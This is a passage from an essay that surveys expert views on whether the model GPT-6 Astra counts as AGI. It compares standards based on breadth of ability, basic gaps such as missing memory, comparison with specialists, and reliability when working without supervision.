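Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the Nature comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the comment changes what AGI has historically meant. Early researchers used the term for robust, flexible ability that carries over to new situations, and Marcus and his colleagues think high benchmark scores don't show this.

They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1960s experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen. Their success didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

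Their more recent example is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same final rating as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident rating. A benchmark that recorded only the ratings would not have shown this difference.

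Quattrociocchi and his co-authors wrote before Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 partly meet their demand for success in new situations. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and reorganise their work around it.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model came out, Marcus (2026) calls Astra impressive. He finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra writes out symbolic models of the games it plays, since he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models. But for him the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are harder to check.

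Walsh's objection is simpler. He would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good prediction because anyone can test it. It also sets a high standard, since a single basic failure would disqualify a system as AGI.

ARC Prize says AGI has not arrived, because the games it uses as tests cover only a small part of what people can learn. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

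The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, because it would learn more from less data. Bach, like Chollet, treats the amount of data a system needs as part of what intelligence means.

### Almost general

In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Even by this limited definition, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

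Mollick thinks these gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. In his trials, for example, Fable did not identify some of its work as dull or childish until he pointed it out.

Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, proposed a similar label after reading the Nature comment. "Jagged" means that a system can perform at expert level in some places and fail in others, and "operational" means judging systems by what they do. He thinks general AI without this unevenness is not far off.

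The writer Benjamin Todd uses much the same facts to conclude that AGI has not arrived. *Do we already have AGI?* follows Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in separating generality (how many tasks a system can do) from capability (how well it does them). Because both scales are continuous, any threshold for AGI is somewhat arbitrary.

Todd still thinks the human level is a natural place to draw the line. Below that level, AI remains a tool that makes its users more productive, but AI that could do almost everything a person can could work independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy. He worries that if current systems are called AGI while the world still looks fairly normal, people will expect true AGI to change little.

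Before Astra, Todd listed tasks that the best models did worse than almost all humans. They included managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat. Some of his examples may be out of date, but users still have to supervise long projects.

Some defenders of current AI say it is already intelligent enough and only needs better software around it. Todd replies that some of the gaps appear to be in the models' own skills, and that building the right software is a large part of the challenge anyway. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support both sides, because better software around the model made a huge difference, but someone had to build it first.

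### Is it the wrong question?

If generality and capability are continuous, there may be no moment at which AGI arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expressed this view in the title of an essay, "AGI is not a milestone". The Nature comment partly agrees, saying that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But it adds that we can recognise clear cases without one, much as we can call someone tall without agreeing on a minimum height.

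Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the Nature comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing, but objects more strongly to the question itself.

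A more radical view is that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people. Yann LeCun's objection to the word "general" is an example. Chen and his co-authors call the view coherent but set it aside because it is too far from the usual debate. Even if the view were right, people would still want to know the answer to the practical question of whether a machine could do everything they can.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but has also said it is "sort of" here. He prefers to describe a continuous rise toward superintelligence. That description is convenient for a company that would rather not have outsiders check whether it has met a definition, but his point about continuity is reasonable.

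Todd recommends replacing the word "AGI" with more specific goals, such as AI that can automate programming, AI research, or most remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost. These could arrive years apart, and each would matter on its own. A single threshold is still useful for forecasts and bets, because someone eventually has to settle them. Reaching AGI also used to trigger terms in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman says it no longer does.

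### Where the disagreement lies

Most of these people agree on what current models can do. They disagree about how much basic gaps matter, which people AI should be compared with, and whether a system has to work reliably without supervision.

#### Can great strengths make up for basic gaps?

The Nature comment points to what the best models can do, while Walsh looks for the simplest thing they can't do. Both can be right. Astra can do mathematics beyond nearly everyone, but it can't remember yesterday's conversation unless someone saves notes for it.

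A system with superhuman mathematical ability but no lasting memory could still have a high average score. Whether that is enough depends on why we are asking. A mathematician who wants help with a proof will hardly mind the missing memory, but a company that wants to replace an office manager will. No human masters everything either, but most human gaps are in specialised skills such as surgery or Portuguese, and people can usually fill them by learning.

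#### Which humans are the standard?

Chen and his co-authors compare a model with an individual person, and few individuals could match its range. Todd prefers to compare it with specialists, because employers don't hire people at random. An employer who needs a contract and a bridge design hires a lawyer and an engineer, so a machine that replaced both would have to match each of them in their own field.

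No person could pass a test that compared them with a different specialist on every task, so it is a poor test of whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence people have. But it is a sensible test of whether machines could replace a whole workforce, because a workforce is made up of specialists.

#### Does it have to work alone?

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides OpenAI's definition of AGI into broad ability and autonomy. Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, it succeeded more often and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

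Small error rates matter much more when nobody is there to catch mistakes. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Working alone, the model would finish 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of these tasks. If a supervisor caught every mistake and the model had one more independent try at that step, it would finish about 98%. The model would therefore seem highly capable to people who supervised it but unreliable to people who left it to work alone.

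The comparison with an oracle shows that an intelligent system need not choose its own goals, but a system can also fail to finish a task it is given. Whether this counts against its intelligence depends on the cause. A brilliant accountant who sometimes mistypes a number is still intelligent, but failing to notice that her report makes no sense would show poor judgement.

#### One model, four verdicts

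The table starts from a standard close to the one in the Nature comment and changes one requirement at a time. Its verdicts are judgements based on the published evidence about Astra.

| Standard | Is GPT-6 Astra general AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with an individual person, let strengths offset gaps, and allow supervision | Yes | It can do expert work in many fields |
| The same, but allow no gap in an ability that nearly every adult has | No | It keeps nothing between sessions without saved notes |
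| The same as the first, but compare it with a specialist in each field | Probably not | Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff |
| The same as the first, but require it to work alone | Probably not | It scored 41.4% on automating workflows |

Some of these verdicts depend on further choices, such as whether saved notes count as memory. If they do, the lack of lasting memory no longer rules Astra out, although Walsh might still find some other basic failure. Better software could also change the verdict on working alone, even if the model stayed the same.
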